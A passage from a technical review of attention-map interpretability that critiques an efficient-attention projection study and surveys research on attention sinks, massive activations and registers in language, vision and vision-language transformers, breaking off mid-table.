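If Naim and Asher kept these settings, efficient attention should equal raw attention for nearly all of SST and AG News, although individual texts can be longer than average and hidden states can be linearly dependent even in a short text. The second experiment would then directly compare the original weights with weights trained adversarially to differ from them, so their efficient versions should differ too.

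Two other datasets from the 2019 debate, hospital records for diabetes and anemia, would have tested the projection better. The records average 1,858 and 2,188 tokens, so even with 256 entries the null space for an average diabetes record has at least 1,601 dimensions. Attention also matters more on these tasks. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests, making all weights equal lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia. Equal weights had made little difference on the two news datasets, AG News and 20 News. Naim and Asher limit their claim to tasks that need information from context.

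### A distance that ignores the tokens

The evidence that the projections agree is a small average Wasserstein distance between the efficient weights of the original model and those of the adversary. One way to compute this distance is to measure how far weight has to move between tokens. Another is to sort each model's weights and average the differences between the two sorted lists. Sorting discards which token each weight belongs to, so moving all the weight from the first word to the last would give a distance of 0.

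The third experiment suggests that Naim and Asher used sorted lists. They replaced each weight a with 1 − a, projected both versions, and reported large distances between them. For sorted lists, the distance between any valid row of n weights and its replacement is exactly 1 − 2/n, the difference between their averages. This distance depends only on the length of the text, and the reported distances closely match the formula.

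| Dataset | 1 − 2/n at average length | Reported distance, a and 1 − a | Reported distance, original and adversary | Normalised difference, original and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0047 | 0.33 |
| AG News | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.0066 | 0.15 |
| SST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.0288 | 0.29 |
| 20 News | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.0236 | 0.70 |

With sorted lists, two valid rows of n weights are at most about 2/n apart. Based on the third column, this maximum averages about 0.02 for IMDB and 0.03 for 20 News. The measured distance is therefore roughly a quarter of the maximum for IMDB (0.0047) and most of it for 20 News (0.0236), although Naim and Asher call the differences negligible.

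The last column comes from their appendix and does take the tokens into account. It divides the length of the difference between the two efficient rows by the sum of their lengths, so identical rows score 0. Two rows that put their weight on entirely different tokens score at least 0.71, and the average on 20 News is 0.70. Naim and Asher consider this measure less robust, but it puts the datasets in the same order as the other distance divided by its maximum. The original and adversarial weights thus remained clearly different after projection.

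### Weights that sum to n − 1

The third experiment was meant to show that different efficient weights lead to different predictions. Replacing the weights changed the predictions by a Wasserstein distance of 0.13 on IMDB, 0.06 on AG News, 0.16 on SST and 0.18 on 20 News. In the second experiment, the corresponding distances ranged from 0.0021 to 0.0509.

However, replacing each attention weight a with 1 − a makes the n weights sum to n − 1, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1. For an average IMDB review, the total rises from 1 to 178, so the decoder receives a sum of hidden states far larger than any average it received in training. The predictions may have changed because of this larger total and not because the weight moved to other words.

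A fairer test would compare two valid rows, as Jain and Wallace had already done by shuffling the weights in each text. In a text short enough that the projection changes nothing, any shuffle that changes the weights also changes the efficient weights, yet the prediction often barely changed. This contradicts the general claim that different efficient weights give different predictions.

Naim and Asher found efficient attention to be fairly uniform, and they also suggest this may explain why equal weights perform well in such models. That could be true for long texts, where projection evens out the weights, but in short texts efficient attention is as uneven as raw attention. A better explanation for why accuracy drops only slightly with equal weights is that several words carry enough evidence for the decision.

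### One row under five methods

The table applies each method to the example of a sink and two words. The output column shows what the head would produce if it used that method's numbers as its attention weights. Norm-based analysis has no entry there because its numbers already include the values.

The second word contributed 0.10 to the output of 0.15, and the first contributed 0.05. Effective attention and norm-based analysis both give the second word twice as much as the first. The two methods that keep the sum at 1 give the first word more than the second, because moving weight from the sink to the first word raises the output, and only a lower weight on the second word can bring it back to 0.15.

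| Method | Sink (value 0) | First word (value 1) | Second word (value 2) | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Efficient attention | 0.758 | 0.333 | −0.092 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Non-negative minimum | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Norm-based analysis | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |

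## 2023 to 2026: attention sinks in large language models

In a large language model's attention maps, the first token usually receives the most attention, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to process endless text in limited memory.

A decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, and Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the predictions get worse. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens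 with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

Other models depended less on the first tokens. Without them, the perplexity of Falcon-7B rose only from 12.12 to 17.90.

### How much weight the first token receives

Papers measure attention sinks differently. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises the threshold to 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the average attention weight on the first token.

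| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | GPT2-XL | heads above 0.3 | 77.0% |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | heads above 0.3 | 92.5% |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | heads above 0.3 | 99.0% |
| Barbero and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | heads above 0.8 | 46.0% |
| Barbero and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | heads above 0.8 | 73.5% |
| Barbero and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | heads above 0.8 | 78.3% |
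| Qiu and colleagues | their baseline model | average share of attention | 46.7% |

Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the first token, but the underlying figure is a share of heads: 78.3% of them give the first token at least 80% of their attention. Averaged over all heads, the first token therefore gets at least 0.783 × 0.8, or 63%, of the attention. This average can also hide large differences between layers. In layer 21 of Qiu and colleagues' baseline, the first token received 83% of the attention.

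The sink does not require meaningful text. Gu and colleagues found a sink in 91% of Llama-3-8B's heads when they fed the model random tokens, but in none when they repeated one token throughout the text. They proved that the repeated tokens all have identical vectors inside the model, so none stands out.

The sink's value vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared its length with that of the median value vector in the same head for five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The typical ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30.

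### When the sink forms

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened it, and it did not form when there was too little training data. If every training text had the same fixed token in second or third place, the sink formed on that token instead.

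Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token usually becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. The network can also distinguish it from later tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, whereas later tokens get averages of value vectors, in which differences partly cancel. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) cites experiments that support this explanation. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink, as did artificially increasing the variance of its attention output, but merely lengthening its vector did not.

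### Weight that has to go somewhere

Xiao and colleagues attribute the sink to the requirement that attention weights sum to 1, which leads a head with nothing useful to add to put its weight on a token that contributes little. Clark and colleagues explained attention to [SEP] in much the same way.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives a short derivation of why this keeps the head's output small. The output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths:

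‖output‖ ≤ α₁‖v₁‖ + α₂‖v₂‖ + …

If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the rest on tokens whose value vectors have length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.19.

Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

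Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the attention heads of their small models before training. In one version, each head had an extra slot with a learned key and a value of zero. In another, each head added a learned constant vector to its output. They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

| Attention head | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra slot | Validation loss |
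|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| extra slot with a value of zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| learned constant added to the output | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |
| sigmoid | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| sigmoid, rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

The slot became the sink even though it could add nothing to the output. When Gu and colleagues gave it a long, fixed value vector, the sink moved back to the first token. The sigmoid removed the sink only when the attention weights did not have to sum to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, it lowered the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10.

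These results are the strongest evidence for the no-op explanation because they show what happens when its supposed cause is changed. However, the models tested were much smaller than those people use.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that sinks tend to coincide with extremely large values inside the model, called massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the vectors of the first token and of the first period or line break each have two entries thousands of times larger than a typical entry. The largest reached 2,622, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations can cause problems in practice. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that those of Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, the upper limit of a common 16-bit number format.

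Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise. The feed-forward network in an early layer (the second in Llama-2-7B, the seventh in Qwen3-8B) responds to one particular direction s in its input h. For a few entries, its output is approximately

λ(s · h)²,

with a very large λ. A token whose vector points along s therefore gets huge values in all these entries at once. The residual connection carries them through the middle layers, until a late layer adds values of the opposite sign and cancels them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single entry of the network's input controls whether the massive activations appear.

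Normalisation turns the huge values into a nearly constant vector that attention heads can use. Before attention, Llama models divide each vector by its length and multiply it by the square root of its number of entries. For example, (2000, 1, −1, 2) becomes about (2, 0.001, −0.001, 0.002). Other small values in the last three entries would give almost the same result. The sink therefore has nearly the same key and value in every text, and the model can learn queries that match that key. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* groups findings of this kind under "outlier circuits".

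*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector lengthens sharply in the same layer where the sink appears. But sinks can form without such massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. In Gu and colleagues' models with an extra slot of value zero, the slot drew heavy attention without massive activations. Massive activations are therefore one way a sink can form, but they don't explain why sinks form.

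### A constant added to every output

Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that models use sinks to add a constant to the output of attention. They ran Llama-2-7B on "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and split each token's attention output into the part from "Summer" and the first period, the two tokens with massive activations, and the part from all other tokens. The part from the sinks was almost identical for every token that received it, and similar for other texts.

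They also replaced the massive activations with fixed values. Setting them to zero lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages over 100 texts gave 68.94%. The model thus needs the massive activations but gets no information about the text from them. This test does not isolate the effect of the constant, because setting the activations to zero changes the sink's key as well as its value.

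An attention sink can add a significant constant to a head's output even if its value vector is short. Let r be the length of the sink's value vector relative to the other tokens' value vectors. At an attention weight of 1/(1 + r), the sink's weighted value vector is as long as those of all the other tokens added together. For the ratios measured in 2026, this weight is 0.95 if r is 0.05 and 0.77 if r is 0.30. Many heads in the Llama 3.1 models could exceed 0.77. If the other tokens' vectors partly cancel, the sink dominates at an even lower weight. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with short value vectors, which have little influence, from those whose value vectors are long enough to dominate the output.

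*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that the constant is useful in models that combine text with other kinds of input. Removing the sink pattern by changing the sink's key did not improve performance, but strengthening the part of each head's output along the sink's value vector did.

However, Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the constant is not the reason sinks form. The sink stayed when they let each head add a learned constant directly. When they gave the heads a slot that could not add anything, the sink moved to that slot. A trained model may still rely on the constant its sink supplies.

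### Protection against over-mixing

Each layer of attention mixes information between tokens, and after enough mixing their vectors become hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that a model needs so many heads that do nothing because their sinks slow this mixing. They therefore expect stronger sinks in larger models and with longer texts.

Both predictions held in their data. In the Llama 3.1 family, larger models had a larger share of heads with a strong sink. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks hardly formed with 128-token texts and became much more common with longer ones.

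In their most direct test, they changed one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. When they removed the opening marker, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. But a model always trained with this marker may malfunction without it. In one of their small models, removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread could be a symptom of that malfunction rather than its cause.

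The over-mixing account complements the no-op account, because a head that adds nothing also does no mixing. Qiu and colleagues trained models that performed better with almost no sinks, so the evidence does not support the stronger suggestion that capable models need them.

### Spectral filters

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) located the sink in a small subspace of a model's vectors. The unembedding matrix turns a model's final vector into a score for each item in its vocabulary, and the matrix's singular value decomposition orders directions by how strongly they affect these scores. Cancedda split the directions into 20 equal bands and called the weakest "dark". In Llama-2-13B, whose vectors have 5,120 entries, the dark band contains 256 directions. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, has its own dark band.

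A spectral filter projects a vector onto some bands and discards the rest. Effective attention applies the same operation to a table of weights after the model has run, whereas Cancedda applied the filters inside the model as it ran and measured how much its predictions worsened on 405 texts.

The feed-forward network in layer 3 (counting from 0) of the 13B model writes a long, almost entirely dark vector onto the first token. When Cancedda filtered this network's output, the predictions stayed poor until the filter let the dark band through. To check that the sink was responsible, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of the vectors between texts. The first token is the same marker in every text, so the swap left it intact and disturbed all the others. The dark band made no special difference in this test, but it did when Cancedda filtered only the first token.

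A filter that kept the dark band but discarded a quarter of the directions after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, but one that removed dark signals after layer 3 made the model repeat "1969" over and over. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which fits the over-mixing account.

A direction can be almost irrelevant to one matrix and essential to another. Suppose two words have the unembedding vectors (1, 0.001) and (−1, 0.001), and the sink's vector is (1, 100). The second entry adds only 0.1 to each word's score, but a key matrix that multiplies this entry has 100 as an input. A small singular value in one matrix is therefore not enough to show that a direction is safe to remove from the model.

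The findings cover only the Llama-2 family, and in its 70B model the sink's vector is dark for the unembedding matrix but not for the embedding matrix. Cancedda also examined other tokens that appear as dark columns in the attention map. From about layer 13, their vectors contain unusually strong dark signals but hardly resemble the first token's vector. Cancedda leaves open in the February 2024 preprint whether these tokens are also sinks, but calls this likely in the abstract of the published version.

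### Correcting a map that contains a sink

The sink's value vector determines whether a correction should remove the sink. The table uses the same raw weights as before, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), for a sink and two words, but the words' value vectors are now (1, 0) and (2, 0). Cells with three numbers give the values for the sink, the first word and the second word, in that order.

| Sink's value vector | Head's output | Effective attention | Norms | Output after dropping the sink and rescaling |
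|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.15, 0) | 0, 0.03, 0.06 | 0, 0.05, 0.10 | (1.5, 0) |
| (0, 0.2) | (0.15, 0.18) | 0.9, 0.03, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.05, 0.10 | (1.5, 0) |
| (0.2, 0) | (0.33, 0) | 0.013, 0.065, 0.131 | 0.18, 0.05, 0.10 | (1.5, 0) |

If the sink's value vector is zero, projection and norms both remove the sink from the map, which is correct if the map is meant to show what is transmitted. If the sink sends a small vector in a direction of its own, both keep it. In the last row, the sink contributes 0.18 of the total 0.33, but effective attention reduces its weight to 0.013 because the words could have supplied the same output. If this 0.18 is a constant that the head adds everywhere, the projection hides the largest contribution to the output and makes the words look more important than they were.

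A constant contains no information about the text, so a reader interested only in words may prefer to leave it out. Subtracting it explicitly would be better than letting the projection redistribute it.

Dropping the sink and rescaling the rest gives (0, 0.5, 0.5) in all three cases, which makes the words' output ten times as large. The raw row (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) also becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the rescaled map no longer distinguishes a nearly idle head from an active one. The map correctly shows how the head divided its attention among the words, but it misrepresents what the head transmitted. Leaving the sink's column blank without rescaling avoids this problem.

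In Xiao and colleagues' first experiment, the model computed with rescaled attention weights. Removing the first tokens from memory made the softmax redistribute their weight among the remaining tokens in every head at once, which raised perplexity to 5,158.

### The null space at 8,192 tokens

All three Llama-2 models in Cancedda's study have value vectors of 128 entries. In a decoder, the row of the attention map at position i covers i tokens, so its null space has at least i − 128 dimensions. The null-space dimensions below assume that the value vectors are as independent as possible.

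| Position in the text | Dimensions of the null space | Share of all dimensions | Average share of its own weight a token keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 256 | 128 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 896 | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 8,192 | 8,064 | 98.4% | 0.016 |

The sink therefore keeps all its weight for the first 128 positions. Later it loses much more than the average token because its value vector is short. Suppose the other value vectors have length 1 and spread evenly over all 128 directions, and the sink's has length 0.2. At position 8,192, the sink keeps about

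0.2² × 128 / 8,192 = 0.0006

of its weight, so a raw weight of 0.8 falls to 0.0005. Yet the sink still sends a vector of length 0.16. If the head spreads the remaining weight of 0.2 over thousands of tokens whose vectors point in different directions, these largely cancel, and almost the whole output comes from the sink. The corrected map would attribute that output to tiny weights on thousands of words.

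The sink would keep more if its value pointed in a direction that other tokens rarely use. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* gives some reason to expect this, since sink values pointed slightly away from the other tokens' values, which were mostly perpendicular to one another or pointed in similar directions. Only a measurement could show how much difference this makes in a long-context decoder, because the earlier projection experiments used BERT and recurrent networks.

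The computation required should not prevent such a study. With the value matrix V in place of T, each row after position 128 requires only the inverse of the 128 × 128 matrix VᵀV. A program can update this matrix as each token arrives, without decomposing all of V again.

### Models built to avoid sinks

Some newer designs give heads another way to output almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues multiply a head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. Their best version has a separate gate for each entry of the output. In a 15-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 fell from 83% to 4%. In the last layer, the gate strengthened the heads' tendency to focus on individual tokens.

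Other designs add a slot to the softmax that has a score but sends nothing. The weight of token i becomes

e^(xᵢ) / (e^s + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens' scores and s is the slot's score, or sink logit. Fixing s at 0 gives a variant known as softmax-off-by-one, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn s for each head. The two words of the example, with values 1 and 2, show how the designs compare.

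| Design | Weight on the first token | Weights on the two words | Not in the map | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax | 0.9 | 0.05, 0.05 | nothing | 0.15 |
| gate on the output | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | gate of 0.1 | 0.15 |
| slot with a sink logit | 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9 on the slot | 0.15 |

The gated map looks the same as an ordinary map with the sink removed and the remaining weights rescaled. It is accurate only together with the gate, which determines how much of the average reaches the rest of the model. When each entry has its own gate, no single number can correct the map, and the value vectors must first be multiplied by the gates. With a sink logit, the words' weights are already the right size, but they sum to less than 1.

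In larger models, a slot for excess attention does not reliably replace the first token as the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink in the style of gpt-oss. It absorbed most of the excess weight in some heads, but the first token remained the sink in others, and the final design omitted the learned sink. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that a 160-million-parameter model using softmax-off-by-one still relied on the first tokens. Its perplexity rose from about 18 to 29,214 without them. Adding a learned sink token to the start of every training text worked better, because the model then needed only that token.

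Gates do not always remove attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate on the value vectors reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. In the paper's own comparison, a gate halved the largest activations, but the change in the sink's share of attention was within the variation between training runs. The gated model also relied more on the end of a 768-token text.

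Lower attention to the first token therefore does not show that the attention went to relevant words instead. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) measured the two separately for QK-MAP, a 7-billion-parameter design. QK-MAP gave the first token less attention than two comparison models did in all 55 combinations of subject area and text length, with texts of up to 512 tokens. To test relevance, the researchers hid a relevant passage among irrelevant ones and compared how much attention each received from the last token of a question. The relevant passage stood out more clearly in QK-MAP than in the comparison models.

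## 2023 to 2026: stray bright patches in image and vision-language models

Transformers that process images have attention sinks too. On an attention map they appear as a few bright squares in an empty part of the picture, such as the sky or a plain wall.

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, adds a vector that encodes the patch's position, and then treats the patches like text tokens. Many models also add a [CLS] token, whose final vector represents the whole image. The usual attention map shows the attention weight from [CLS] to each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads and laid over the image as a grid.

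In DINO, an image model from 2021, the bright areas of this map often followed the outline of the main object. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found stray bright patches in the background of the maps from DINO's successor, DINOv2. They found the same in DeiT-III, which learned from labelled images, and OpenCLIP, which learned from images with captions. DINO and DINOv2 both learned from images alone, so the kind of training cannot be the only cause.

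### Patches with very long vectors

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches end up with a vector of length 0 to 100, but 2.37% end up with one longer than 150. Darcet and colleagues call these patches outliers. They emerge around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest have them. Most outliers lie on patches that closely resemble their four neighbours, so the model loses little by discarding an outlier patch's content.

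Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these measurements in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found that outliers in the largest DINOv2 were about 2.5 times as likely as other patches to lie in areas with little information. In the next smaller DINOv2 they examined, a patch could dominate the attention map even though its vector had an ordinary length, so a bright patch is not always an outlier. They also found outliers in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, so model size alone does not determine whether outliers form.

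### What the outliers encode

Darcet and colleagues tested what information a patch vector holds by training linear models to predict various facts from a single vector. The table shows the linear models' accuracy for the largest DINOv2 model.

| Fact to predict | Ordinary patch | Outlier | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| class of the image (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
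| type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Outliers were also less useful for reconstructing their patches' pixels. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright square over the sky in an attention map would have little to do with the sky itself.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, gave causal evidence that outliers lose their local content. CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, often misclassifies a picture if someone has written a misleading word on the object. This attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the written words, the rate fell to 7.5%, close to the 7.6% they measured when they covered the words.

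It is less clear whether the model needs the global information in the outliers. Suppressing the outliers in OpenCLIP lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, but Jiang and colleagues report that a bias in the attention layers can replace them. If that bias is the same for every image, the model needs something constant from the outliers rather than information about the particular image. This would match the finding that Llama-2-7B worked normally with its massive activations fixed at their averages.

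In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) found instead that outliers mostly encode texture and background. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few recognisable features. However, they studied layer 8 of the small DINOv2, a size in which Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers. They also selected the longest 2.37% of the vectors, which picks out some patches even if none is unusual. Their result may therefore describe ordinary background patches.

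### Giving the model somewhere else to write

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Each register starts as a learned vector, passes through all the layers with the patches, and is discarded at the end. They trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with and without registers. In the models with registers, the unusually long vectors appeared in the registers and no longer in any patch. One register was enough to clear the visible artefacts from DINOv2's maps. Darcet and colleagues used four, which added less than 2% to the computation. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, for example from 84.3% to 84.8% on ImageNet for DINOv2.

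Registers of this kind require retraining the model from scratch. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by editing a trained model as it runs. In OpenCLIP, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons (single entries inside the feed-forward networks) that respond strongly at every outlier position.

1. Run the model on sample images and find the neurons with the highest average activation at the outlier positions.
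2. Add one extra token, which starts as a vector of zeros.
3. For each of these neurons, copy its highest activation to the extra token and set its activation at all other tokens to zero.

The long vector then forms on the extra token, called a test-time register. In DINOv2, a linear model predicted the ImageNet class from this token with 84.5% accuracy, the same as from an original outlier, compared with 73.3% from a patch in the centre of the image.

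Varma and colleagues tested how much a model relies on its trained registers. Removing the five most active features from the registers reduced the similarity of the model's patch vectors to the originals by 48.17%, and removing the five least active reduced it by 47.05%, so the effect hardly depended on what the features encode. Replacing one of the four registers with its average did almost no harm, but replacing two caused a sharp change.

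### Do cleaner maps match the objects?

A map without stray patches looks better but is not necessarily more accurate. Jiang and colleagues compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. They divided each map into a bright and a dark part and measured the overlap between the bright part and the object as the area they share divided by the area that either covers.

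They also ran LOST, a method that finds objects without labels. It uses the patches' key, query or value vectors rather than the attention map. Its score is the percentage of pictures in the VOC 2007 collection in which it locates an object correctly.

| Model | Overlap of map and object | Pixels classified correctly | Objects found by LOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 32.2 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 56.2 |
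| DINOv2 with a test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 | 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP with a test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 | 30.9 |

The two tests gave conflicting results. For DINOv2, the test-time register greatly improved object discovery but barely changed the overlap between map and object. For OpenCLIP, it greatly improved the overlap but barely changed object discovery. The model with trained registers had less overlap than the one without, though it classified a larger share of pixels correctly. It came from a separate training run, so the registers may not be responsible for the whole difference.

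Darcet and colleagues had also found OpenCLIP to be an exception in their LOST tests on VOC 2007. Trained registers raised the score from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, but lowered it from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP. The original DINO, which has no outliers or registers, scored 61.9.

The outliers were no longer visible in OpenCLIP's value vectors, which LOST used for that model. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the value matrix W^V maps the outliers' unusual component to zero. That component would then lie in the null space of W^V, which contains directions in a single token's vector, whereas the null space used in effective attention contains lists of token weights that cancel. The two are related, because if W^V mapped a patch's entire vector to zero, the patch would have a row of zeros in T, and effective attention would remove all its weight. If only the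 unusual component disappears, the rest of the patch's vector can still contribute to the output. Darcet and colleagues based their suggestion on pictures of intermediate results and left the measurement to future work.

### The same patches for every word

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder, usually a vision transformer, produces the patch vectors. A small network converts these into tokens, which a language model processes together with the text. An attention map for such a model shows how much weight a word in the question or answer gives to each image token.

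Outliers in the encoder can carry over into this map. When Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, stray patches disappeared from the language model's maps in their examples, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. They did not measure whether these maps matched the relevant objects better.

The language model can also produce its own image sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *See What You Are Told* that the maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B highlight the same few irrelevant patches for every word. These tokens have massive activations in the same two vector entries as the token that opens the text, which is the language model's usual sink. When they blocked the text's attention to these visual sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. The sinks' weighted vectors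 also had small norms.

Kang and colleagues treated the attention weight on sinks as a surplus that the model could use better elsewhere. They selected heads that give most of their image attention to tokens other than sinks. In these heads, they moved 60% of the weight on all sinks, including those in the text, to the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. All six models they tested improved on every benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a set of questions about pictures, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people. When they did this in all heads, the scores fell to zero.

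These gains show that a changed model can answer better, but they are not evidence that a cleaned version of the original map shows what the original model used.

### Keys that point towards the text sink

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026) studies what turns an image token into a sink in ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. Most measurements use V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large pictures, with a box marking the object each question is about. The paper counts an image token as a visual sink if it lies outside this box and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the weight were spread evenly over the image.

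In seven of the models, visual sinks received between 24% and 81% of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest. This share seems to depend largely on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and their sinks received 2% and 24% respectively.

The researchers compared six ways of detecting the sinks. The best was the cosine similarity between an image token's key and the key of the text sink, after subtracting the average image key k̄ from both:

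similarity of token j = cos(k_j − k̄, k_sink − k̄).

In all seven models, a sink had a higher key similarity than another image token at least 99% of the time. The length of the token's whole vector, which is related to the massive activations that Kang and colleagues used, was unreliable. In one Gemma-4 model, it ranked the sink higher only 25% of the time. Key similarity also has a weakness in Gemma-4, where a few other tokens score higher than the sinks.

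Two interventions on 20 pictures tested whether a key's direction causes the attention. The first removed the direction of the text sink's key from the keys of the image sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut the image sinks' share of the image attention from 68% to 0%, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. The second copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, which received 91% to 97% of the image attention in the four models tested.

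In Pixtral, removing the direction completely only halved the sink's share, because the other image keys point away from the text sink and a key with no component in that direction still stands out. The final version of the edit therefore moves the component to the median of the image keys:

new key = k_j − (k_j · u − median) u,

where u is the text sink's key scaled to length 1. The edit applies only to image tokens with a similarity above 0.5 and leaves queries and values as they are.

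### Editing a key and projecting the weights

A small example shows how this edit differs from effective attention. Suppose a query (3, 1) can attend to four tokens, with keys (2, 0) for the text sink, (1.8, 0) for a stray patch, (0, 1) for a patch on the object and (0, 0) for a background patch. Without the division by √d_k, the scores are 6, 5.4, 1 and 0. The direction u is (1, 0), and the image keys' components along it are 1.8, 0 and 0, with a median of 0. The edit therefore changes the stray patch's key to (0, 0) and its score to 0.

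Let both sinks have the value 0, the object patch 2 and the background patch 1.

| Method | Text sink | Stray patch | Object patch | Background patch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
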